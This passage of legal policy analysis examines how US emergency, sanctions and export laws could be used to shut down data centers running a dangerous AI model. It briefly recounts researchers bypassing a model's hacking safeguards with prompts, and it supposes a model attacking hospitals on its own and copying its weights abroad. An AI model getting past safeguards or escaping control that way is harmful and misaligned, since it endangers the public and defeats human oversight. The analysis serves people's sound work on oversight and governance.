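4. **Directive to the developer.** From a stated hour it must not use those processors, or the network links serving them, to train or run any model that the order does not permit.
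5. **Directive to the operator.** If the developer has not complied by that hour, the operator must cut power to the listed halls and to no others.
6. **Dates and adjustment.** The order starts and ends on fixed dates, and names an official who can vary it within hours if it endangers someone.

The other items depend on the third, which supplies the defense use that the gold-mine order had and a bare ban lacks. That use has to be real. If investigators need computing to trace an intrusion and repair the damage, the order is a fairly ordinary exercise of the power. If the reserved processors sit idle for months, the developer will tell the judge that the shortage was invented, so officials would do well to use at least some of the capacity.

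The order would not keep the model off other machines, because the developer could move it to a cloud company. Officials would then need to send matching directives to the large American providers. Together, these would begin to look like control of the general market, which requires the extra findings. The order would also have little effect on data centers in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. The Act has no clause extending Title I to facilities overseas, and American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. The government could try to bar the developer, as an American company, from moving its services abroad, but the buildings there and the firms that run them are outside the Act.

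The six facts for the Act are these:

1. **Who signs.** The President can sign. Under a 2012 executive order he has delegated most materials, services and facilities to the Secretary of Commerce, who would be the natural signatory for computing. He can move these delegations whenever he likes. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes an order that September letting both departments use certain energy powers independently.
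2. **What comes first.** A written determination that the program served is necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and under the Commerce rules an allocation plan that describes the shortage and the effect on civilian customers. An order controlling a general market needs the two extra findings and, under the 2012 delegation, the President's approval. No emergency declaration is necessary today. The bill to renew the Act for five years, H.R. 7688, would limit Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It left committee by 41 votes to 0 in April, but in August it still had no counterpart in the Senate.
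3. **Shortest documented time.** Four days. On April 3, 2020, Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency to keep scarce protective equipment in the country, and its rule forbidding unapproved exports took effect on April 7. That was an allocation order that prohibited something, issued to a whole industry. Officials have not yet shown how fast they could write one for a single data center. The gold mines had a further seven days to stop digging.
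4. **What, and of whom.** Reserving capacity, serving the government first, and, more doubtfully, stopping. An order can bind the developer, the operator, the owner and any cloud company, within the United States.
5. **How long.** Until the end date in the order. L-208 lasted from October 1942 to the middle of 1945. Whether an order would outlive a lapse of Title I is a question that officials should not want to litigate.
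6. **Who reviews.** The federal courts. The Act exempts its regulations from the procedural provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, but leaves that statute's chapter on judicial review in place. If the Commerce Secretary signed the order, a developer could argue that the department's reasons do not fit the evidence, as well as that the order exceeds the Act or violates the Constitution. Against a bare stop order, the absence of a shortage would support the first two arguments.

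## How much domestic compute the International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main American sanctions law, expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the use of property. Lawyers defending a stop order under it would not have to argue, as they would under the Defense Production Act, that "allocate" can mean "forbid". But they would have difficulty showing a foreign connection, because the Act covers threats from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest, and the developer in the test case is an American company that built its model at home.

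### The powers and their conditions

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the President must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and may use the Act only to deal with that threat, not "for any other purpose".

Once the President has declared an emergency, section 1702 gives him nine powers, from investigating to prohibiting, over the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, import or export of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". His orders can bind any person subject to American jurisdiction and any property within it. The power over "use" matters most for a data center, because an order could prohibit a developer from using a hall. The power to "direct and compel" could make the building's operator cut the electricity.

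The Act lets the President confiscate a data center or other property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he finds took part. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* includes the order George W. Bush signed on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, which transferred frozen Iraqi state funds in American accounts to the Treasury. The President cannot use this power to confiscate an American developer's property, even in wartime.

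Three supporting provisions would help officials carry out a shutdown. The President can demand records and sworn reports about foreign property interests, which could help officials identify the right data hall before they act. Anyone who complies in good faith, including a building's operator, is protected from liability, much as under the Defense Production Act. The penalties are far heavier than that Act's $10,000 fine. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 (since raised for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction, which could ruin a company with a billion-dollar lease. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

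### What counts as a foreign interest

The Act does not define "interest". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs most American sanctions, defines it by regulation as an interest of any nature, direct or indirect, and counts leases, contracts and services as property. Courts have mostly accepted a broad reading. When the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, the charity argued that an American corporation owned them. The Seventh Circuit ruled in 2002 that the Act's reach depended on who benefited from the assets, even when an American corporation held legal title.

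The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Texas, has been stricter about what counts as property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), it held that the Treasury could not block certain software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own, alter or control that software. A model on a developer's private servers is different because the developer can exclude everyone else from it, but the court's reasoning might apply to a model that had escaped all control.

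These definitions give different results for data centers with different owners and tenants.

**A Gulf or Japanese investor.** Gulf and Japanese investors commonly own part of American data centers. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi were among the first equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. Suppose a Gulf fund owns a fifth of the company that owns the Texas building. The fund plainly has an interest in its shares. It is less clear that it has an interest in the building, because a company's assets belong to the company, though the Treasury's definition includes "indirect" interests, which helps the government. Under the Treasury's usual rule, a company counts as blocked only if blocked persons together own at least half of it. Sanctioning the fund would therefore freeze its shares and dividends but leave the computers running. If the fund owned 60 percent, sanctioning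 it would also block the building, but the President would have sanctioned an ally's investment fund to stop an American tenant.

The Act works well against a foreign tenant in a data center. The tenant holds the lease and owns the machines, so an order blocking it would bar the landlord, electricity supplier and network provider from serving it. The order would not affect an American developer in the next hall unless that developer rented machines from the foreign tenant. Officials could then prohibit the developer from using those machines because they are foreign property.

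If the building, machines, model and customers are all American, the President has no foreign property to regulate. But there is usually some foreign connection, such as a foreign bank's security interest in the chips, a maintenance contract with a foreign firm, or subscriptions sold overseas. Each of these supports an order about that contract. An order closing the whole site because a foreign firm services its cooling pumps would have a very weak legal basis, and a judge would probably recognize that.

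If the President could show a foreign threat, he could bar the developer from using its leased halls in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi more easily than its halls in Texas. An American company is subject to American jurisdiction wherever it operates, and the foreign leases are contracts with foreign nationals if local firms own the buildings. The order would not bind the German and Emirati operators, though.

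### Whether a model built at home can be a foreign threat

The Act requires a threat from abroad as well as a foreign interest in the property. A passive Japanese shareholder's stake could meet the property requirement, but it would not make the threat from a model a foreign one.

How foreign the threat is depends on what the model is doing and for whom. If foreign spies or criminals are using it through paid accounts, the threat and the contracts are both foreign, and an order to cut off those users would be an ordinary use of the Act. If foreign hackers have stolen the model's weights, the threat is also foreign, and section 1708, a later addition to the Act, lets the President block the property of foreigners who carry out major thefts of trade secrets by hacking. But the threat then comes from the stolen copy, which switching off the Texas data halls would not affect. If the Texas copy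 is breaking into American hospitals by itself, the only foreign part of the threat is that the model has duplicates abroad.

The government would probably describe the three copies as one system and claim that the two-thirds of its operations abroad are a "substantial part". That might be enough for the emergency declaration, which judges would probably not overturn. In 2025 Trump declared that America's trade deficits were a foreign threat, although they result partly from what Americans choose to buy. The Supreme Court decided the tariff cases without ruling on that finding.

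The order is more vulnerable than the declaration, because the Act lets the President use his powers only to "deal with" the declared threat. In 2025 the Court of International Trade held that tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China did not deal with the drug trafficking that Trump had cited to justify them. The higher courts decided the case on another ground, so a developer could still argue that closing a data hall in Texas does not deal with a threat in Frankfurt.

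### How a blocking order works

A blocking order freezes property without changing who owns it. The President signs an executive order that declares or cites an emergency and either names the people affected or tells a cabinet secretary how to choose them. Once property is blocked, nobody subject to American jurisdiction may move it, pay for it or otherwise deal in it. These orders usually take effect on signature, without warning, because an owner who knew in advance could move money in seconds.

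The Act also lets officials block assets before they finish their inquiry, under a power Congress added in October 2001. The Treasury used it against Global Relief that December and did not designate the charity as a supporter of terrorism until ten months later. An official facing a dangerous model would also want to block first and finish the inquiry later. The Ninth Circuit has since held, in a case about an Oregon charity, that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze a domestic organization's assets. That ruling does not bind judges in Texas, but a careful official would ask for a warrant anyway.

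After officials freeze a data hall under the Act, its processors keep running until someone cuts off the electricity and the backup power runs out. To shut it down by a set time, officials would also have to order the operator to do so, using the Act's power to direct and compel.

Licences reduce these effects. A general licence lets everyone do a described kind of business despite the order, and a specific licence lets one applicant complete one transaction. When the Treasury sanctioned the Russian aluminum producer Rusal in April 2018, it licensed customers to wind down their dealings, extended the licence repeatedly as metal markets reacted, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019. For a shared building, a general licence issued with the order could keep the other tenants' halls running.

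### The exemption for information

The Act bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added the protection for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized magazines from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. According to the 1994 conference report, quoted in *Marland v. Trump*, Congress chose "directly or indirectly" to give the exemption a broad scope.

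The leading test came in 2020, when Trump tried to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department prohibited five kinds of service to the app. One prohibition barred app stores from distributing it after September 27. Another, due to start on November 12, barred companies from providing the internet hosting that kept it working. The hosting ban is the closest the government has come to using the Act to shut down computing, because it applied to the firms running the servers and would have disabled the app without placing any restrictions on its users.

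None of the prohibitions on TikTok took effect. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on the night it was due to begin, nine days after TikTok sued. The government argued that it had regulated only business-to-business dealings. Judge Carl Nichols answered that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users to zero, which at least indirectly regulated the films, photographs and news that those users exchanged with people abroad. On October 30, a judge in Pennsylvania ruled for a group of TikTok users and blocked all five prohibitions. According to the American Society of International Law's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, she too considered the effect on users rather than the business-to-business label.

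On December 7, 2020, Nichols blocked the hosting ban and the remaining restrictions in a second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* ruling. He rejected the government's claim that cyber-espionage fell outside the exemption (Hogan Lovells, *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*). He also found that the Commerce Department had probably broken administrative law by failing to consider workable alternatives (Wiley, *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*). An official drafting a stop order should therefore record why cutting off some users, or disabling one capability, would not have been enough.

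The exemption could protect an AI company in much the same way. A customer in Paris who asks an American model for an essay receives text from the United States, and a hosting ban would end that export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the June order to Anthropic, calls the model and its outputs "arguably informational materials". On June 23, 2026, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order and made that argument.

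The government would have a stronger argument than it had against TikTok, at least if the model acts as well as writes. Nichols stressed that TikTok existed primarily to share protected material. He distinguished *Walsh v. Brady*, in which the appeals court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that made it harder for a man to import Cuban posters. The court reasoned that the burden on importing them was too remote. An order against software agents that are breaking into power companies would resemble the travel rule more than the TikTok ban, and an order against a training run with no users would not block any exports.

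Other limits on the exemption are less certain. It covers imports and exports, and a Lawfare analysis questioned whether Nichols read that wording too simply. The exemption also excludes some exports that the government controls for nonproliferation or antiterrorism reasons, but the statute identifies them by citing two sections that Congress repealed in 2018. No appeals court settled these questions, because Joe Biden withdrew the TikTok order in 2021 while the appeals were pending.

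Foreign customers are the easiest foreign interest for the government to find in an American AI company, but serving them also triggers the exemption. If the company serves only Americans, the exemption no longer applies, but the government also loses the jurisdiction that foreign customers gave it.

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app with 19 million American users, one day before it was to start. The judge found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions. GBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) reported that she accepted the government's security interest as significant but thought the government had offered "scant" evidence that the ban would serve that interest. WeChat's users brought the suit, not the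 company, so a developer's customers could get a stop order blocked even if the developer obeyed it without complaint.

The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that those injunctions left in place a separate order of August 14, 2020, which told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. That order used the foreign-investment review provisions of the Defense Production Act, which let the President undo a foreign purchase. In May 2024 Biden used the same provisions against MineOne, a Chinese-controlled cryptocurrency miner near a missile base in Wyoming, and gave it 90 days to remove its equipment. If foreigners have bought a data center, these provisions are a slow way to act against it, but they are better tested than a sanctions order.

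### What the tariff ruling implies

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the first time on whether the Act allows tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six justices held that it does not. The Act does not mention tariffs or duties, and Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for a stop order. The Court rejected the tariffs because they raise revenue, which made them "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress listed in the Act. A stop order raises no revenue, and "prohibit" is one of the listed powers. The dissenters, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, observed that nobody disputed the President's power to embargo every import from a given country.

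Some of the Court's reasoning supports a narrower reach. Roberts, writing for the majority, described the nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer with customers or leases abroad fits that description, but only in its foreign business. The phrase was not necessary to the decision, and the Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. Any company resisting a stop order would still quote the phrase prominently.

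Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs and rejected an exception for emergency statutes, noting that dozens of emergencies declared under the Act were still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result from the statute's words alone, so no majority has decided whether the doctrine applies to the Act. Roberts thought it significant that no President had found a tariff power in the Act in half a century. A developer could likewise argue that using the Act to shut down a data center with no foreign link would be new, because earlier orders that froze domestic organizations or targeted apps relied on a foreign beneficiary or parent.

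An unlawful order may stay in force for a long time or hardly at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, which kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court ruled. TikTok's app-store ban never took effect. A judge asked to let a dangerous model back online before trial might well leave the order in force while the case continued, but the government could not count on that.

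### Two emergencies already in force

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, declared an emergency over communications and computing technology from suppliers that "foreign adversaries" own, control or direct. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in such technology, and it was the basis for the TikTok order. In June 2024 the department used it to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling in the United States, but let existing customers receive updates for about 100 more days.

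If the model in the Texas halls came from a Chinese laboratory, this order would be the natural starting point, and the President would not need to declare anything new. The order does not suit a model built by an American company. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it "ill-fitting" as a basis for the June directive because it targets imports and depends on identifying a foreign adversary. The essay adds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letter the Commerce Department used to restrict Anthropic. But the Act lets the President act by "instructions", so he could probably address one company by name if the required foreign element were present.

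The newer emergency concerns electrical equipment. Trump signed Executive Order 14420 on August 26, 2026, reviving and expanding a 2020 order that Biden had revoked, as Akin's *Return of the Bulk-Power Executive Order* explains. The new order prohibits new purchases of certain foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid when the supplier has ties to a hostile government and the Energy Secretary finds a serious risk.

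The provision on installed equipment matters more for a shutdown because it lets the Secretary, after making the same findings, order owners to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove that equipment despite any contract. The White House text lists transformers, battery storage, backup generators, industrial controls and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that carry a site through the first moments of a power cut) that support critical infrastructure. Large data centers contain most of this equipment. Holland & Knight (2026) counts data center operators among the firms that should expect closer scrutiny.

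The grid-equipment emergency comes closer than any other to an existing power over American-owned data centers, because an order to disconnect the main transformers could shut down a site in an afternoon. But the power depends on where the equipment came from, regardless of what the computers are doing. It covers equipment used in grid substations, control rooms and power stations but not local distribution, so a site with its own high-voltage substation is more exposed than one on an ordinary city supply. The Secretary must consider reliability, safety and the availability of replacements before ordering a disconnection. The rules specifying which suppliers and equipment are covered are due by December 24, 2026, according to McGuireWoods (2026). If the Secretary disconnected a transformer the week after its owner refused to stop a model, the owner would argue in court that the Secretary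 had used the Act for "any other purpose" than the declared emergency, which the Act forbids, and would probably be right.

### The six facts

1. **Who signs.** The President declares the emergency and can delegate the orders that follow. The Treasury usually handles blocking, Commerce handles foreign computing technology, and Energy handles grid equipment.
2. **What comes first.** An emergency declaration about a threat with a substantial foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property. The President must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterwards.
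3. **Shortest documented time.** One day between orders. In April 2025 Trump raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 84 percent under the Act, and to 125 percent the next day. A blocking order can bind on signature. Against an online service the record is slower: the Commerce Department took 43 days after the TikTok order to list its prohibitions, and set the hosting ban for day 98.
4. **What, and of whom.** Freezing property, prohibiting its use, or directing someone to act. An order can bind any American company anywhere and anyone in the United States, but only in relation to foreign property. It fits a foreign tenant well and the Texas copy in the test case badly.
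5. **How long.** For as long as the President renews the emergency each year.
6. **Who reviews.** The federal courts, on whether the order exceeds the Act, rests on adequate reasons and respects free speech. The government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

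## Export controls and the reach of US orders abroad

The sanctions statute gave the President little power over the test case because an American developer's own model is not foreign property. Export law lets the Commerce Department regulate an American product, whoever owns it, when it leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. The department first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on June 12, 2026, in its letter to Anthropic.

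### The order and its clock

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they share one underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

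The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes its main sentence, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence to send either model to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A foreign person here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone before midnight.

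Access returned more slowly:

- On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, their foreign employees.
- On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed on X, as Fortune (2026) reported.
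- On July 1, Fable 5 came back for users worldwide.

Besides a pause, the order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and to promise officials earlier access to future models. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It is less clear whether the order removed any danger. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

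### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many items with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a published list through a formal rule. It can also impose controls by sending an "is informed" letter, which does not require a formal rule and which BIS does not publish.

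In the chip trade, these letters typically require licences for sales to specific Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programs, and they often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Anthropic letter covered every foreigner, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The lack of a sign-off requirement helps explain how quickly BIS acted. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they ignore the voluntary arrangements in the President's June executive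 order.

The Harvard Law Review essay identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence work for a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to such work. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

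Section 744.22 seems far too narrow for an order covering every customer in Toronto or Paris. The government's best argument is the risk of diversion, since someone in Beijing can use an account opened in Toronto. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit the provision much better than Amazon's report does. But the claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

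The emerging-technology provision has its own procedural problem. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked for the factual basis of any military-intelligence finding. Kessler's testimony suggests that the interagency process did not happen. A judge could hold that a letter relying on this provision requires that process, even if Kessler is right that "is informed" letters in general do not. The order would then depend on section 744.22 alone.

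The department also has not published a standard for when a model is dangerous enough to control. Hoefer contrasts two possible tests. The first asks whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under that test, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would be a strong defense. The second would let officials act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even a common one. It is easier to apply and would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.

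### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Sending a model's weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export on almost any reading, but it is much less clear that Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Frankfurt types a question and gets an answer from a server in the United States.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the deemed-export rule, which covers a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a hosted model is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. It notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source from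 it.

In reply, Commerce would probably cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the company would find the argument awkward to dismiss. But because distillation takes so many queries, the risk is a better reason to limit bulk use or ban suspicious accounts than to cut off ordinary users abroad, such as a Canadian who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

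On November 15, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. It had previously advised that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the regulations because the supplier ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, apparently believing that it needed a change in the statute.

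The November rule also removed the Biden administration's control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had already said it would not enforce that control. Without it, an official who wanted to restrict another American model would probably have to rely on a letter again, and on the same disputed reading of "export".

### The lawsuit that ended early

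Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers, sued officials including Lutnick in federal court in Washington on June 23. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion said that it had immediately lost its main development tool and that the harm was "existential" because its competitors were moving so fast. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

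Legion had dropped the case by July 7 because the government had rescinded the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge had ruled on whether the order was legal. A plaintiff that drops a case voluntarily can usually sue again, but Legion has nothing left to challenge unless the department sends another letter. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

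The lawsuit might well have failed. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use the most common argument against a federal agency, that its reasons do not match its evidence. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory power. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed the second kind of claim but required an extreme error, well beyond an ordinary misreading of the statute, and refused to suspend the listing.

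The broad reading of "release" might meet that description, since the bureau had rejected a similar reading. But a judge who found the question merely difficult would have to let the order stand. Export law is therefore the safest federal power for a government that wants to act before explaining its reasons.

### What stayed on

The June order stopped people from using two models, but data centers kept running and serving customers. Anthropic's other models were unaffected. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic gave notice that open Fable sessions would end with an error and new ones would run on another model.

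Anthropic could also keep running both models, as long as no foreign person had access. It evidently kept working with Fable, because it spent the next two weeks testing the reported technique and building the new classifier. An order to stop the computers would have made that work harder.

The letter is therefore much less useful when the danger comes from the model itself rather than from its customers. If the model in the Texas halls were breaking into hospitals' computer systems with no customer directing it, a ban on foreign access would leave it running. If it copied its weights to a computer abroad, that would be an export, but the developer's failure to get a licence would be a minor problem compared with the copy itself.

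### Foreign subsidiaries and foreign-made chips

American companies must follow export law, like sanctions, wherever they operate. A federal judge can order an American developer to switch off its servers in Frankfurt and hold it in contempt if it refuses. This is harder if the developer leases the site through a subsidiary incorporated in Germany, because the subsidiary is a German company. The US government can press the parent to instruct the subsidiary, or it can claim direct authority over the subsidiary because Americans own it. US sanctions on Iran apply to such subsidiaries directly, and the American parent pays the penalty if the subsidiary violates them.

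American export rules also apply to American chips after they leave the country, so reselling one to a third country, or to a new user in the same country, may need an American licence. The foreign direct product rule extends this to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them manufactured in Taiwan. BIS therefore claims authority over nearly every advanced AI chip in a data center in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, whoever owns it.

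Traditionally, that authority applied when a chip moved or changed hands, and installed chips needed no further permission. The November rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to November 19, goes further by requiring a licence for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a small fraction of a large site's capacity.

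The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data center later begins serving a restricted customer at that scale, its owner or operator must get US authorization. BIS can also impose the requirement by notifying a particular party. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to determine within 90 days whether their existing operations need authorization.

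This rule comes closer than any other export control to a power over a running foreign data center. It would still have little effect in the test case, because the developer is American and the rule does not restrict it. Even if a tenant were Chinese, the operator could comply by cutting off that tenant without shutting down the rest of the building.

### Conditions on Gulf chip licences

The US government has more influence in Abu Dhabi, because the site there needs its permission for chips. Under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight, advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only certain preapproved entities take part in the transaction. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips and reporting requirements for the buyer. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most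 advanced chips to the Emirati company G42, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements.

An export licence can be a weak tool for stopping the use of chips that have already arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may suspend or revoke a licence without notice, but that mainly blocks future deliveries. To affect an operating data center, the licence has to set conditions on how the buyer uses the chips after delivery. If the buyer breaks a condition, the regulations forbid anyone who knows of the violation to keep using or servicing the chips. A licence could also require the operator to halt a named tenant's work at the US government's request. That would be the nearest thing to an American stop order in the UAE, but officials would have to include the requirement before the chips shipped.

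Future deliveries may matter more than any clause. A site that expects more shipments has a strong reason to do what the US government asks, even without a legal duty. Gulf governments also have their own powers, and an Emirati operator would probably not cut off a major tenant without consulting its government.

If a company defies export law, BIS can issue a denial order, which bars it from dealing in American exports. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE received one in April 2018 and announced about three weeks later that its main operations had ceased for lack of American parts. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed.

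Such an order against the developer would forbid others to maintain or repair its exported machines in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi. It would take effect more slowly than the ZTE order, since a finished data hall needs fewer new parts than a phone factory. The standard terms define servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. They don't list supplying electricity, so the hall could keep running until enough equipment broke down.

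### How European courts have answered

European courts dealt with American orders to local subsidiaries long before AI. *Fruehauf v. Massardy*, which the Paris Court of Appeal decided in May 1965, concerned a French trailer maker whose majority owner was Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit. The French company had agreed to supply 60 trailers to the truck maker Berliet, which was reselling them to China. The US Treasury told the American parent to have the contract cancelled. The American directors, who held a majority on the French company's board, were ready to obey, but the French directors went to court.

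A commercial court took control of the company from its board and appointed an administrator for three months to fulfil the contract. The Court of Appeal upheld this because cancelling the contract would expose the company to damages it might not survive and threaten more than 600 jobs. It also reasoned that judges should put the company's interest ahead of the wishes of its majority shareholder. The Treasury then dropped the matter, accepting that the parent no longer controlled its subsidiary.

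The ruling rested on French company law, and the court did not need to decide whether the American order was valid. The same reasoning would help a German subsidiary only if obeying the US order threatened to ruin it, and losing one model for a month probably would not. The directors of a German limited company must also generally follow their shareholders' lawful instructions, so they would have less room to resist than the French directors had. The trailer sale that the Paris court protected endangered nobody in France, but a German judge asked to keep a harmful model online would have to consider the hospitals it was attacking.

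In June 1982 Ronald Reagan extended controls on oil and gas equipment exports to the Soviet Union to cover foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, then refused to deliver geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer that meant to send them to the Soviet Union. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*, the president of the District Court in The Hague addressed the question of American jurisdiction and ordered Sensor to deliver, with a daily fine for delay.

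He held that Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, whoever owned it. International law did not allow the United States to regulate it on the basis of American ownership, and the sale had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. The American order was therefore no excuse for breaking a contract under Dutch law.

The Sensor judgment would matter to the Frankfurt building's operator. If BIS wrote to the operator directly and the operator cut off the developer, the developer could sue in Germany for breach of the lease. The American letter might not protect the operator, because the immunity that American statutes give to companies that comply in good faith does not bind a German court. A careful operator would ask for a lease clause allowing it to follow American export law, which would help a great deal.

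But *Sensor* concerned authority over a company. An order about American-designed chips has a stronger basis, because European governments have long tolerated American controls on the re-export of American goods, despite complaints. Companies that disobey also risk losing American supplies, and a European court cannot protect them from that. In August 1982 the French government compelled Dresser France, another American-owned subsidiary, to ship compressors for the same Soviet project. Within days, the Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November, after months of protest from allies.

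### The EU Blocking Statute

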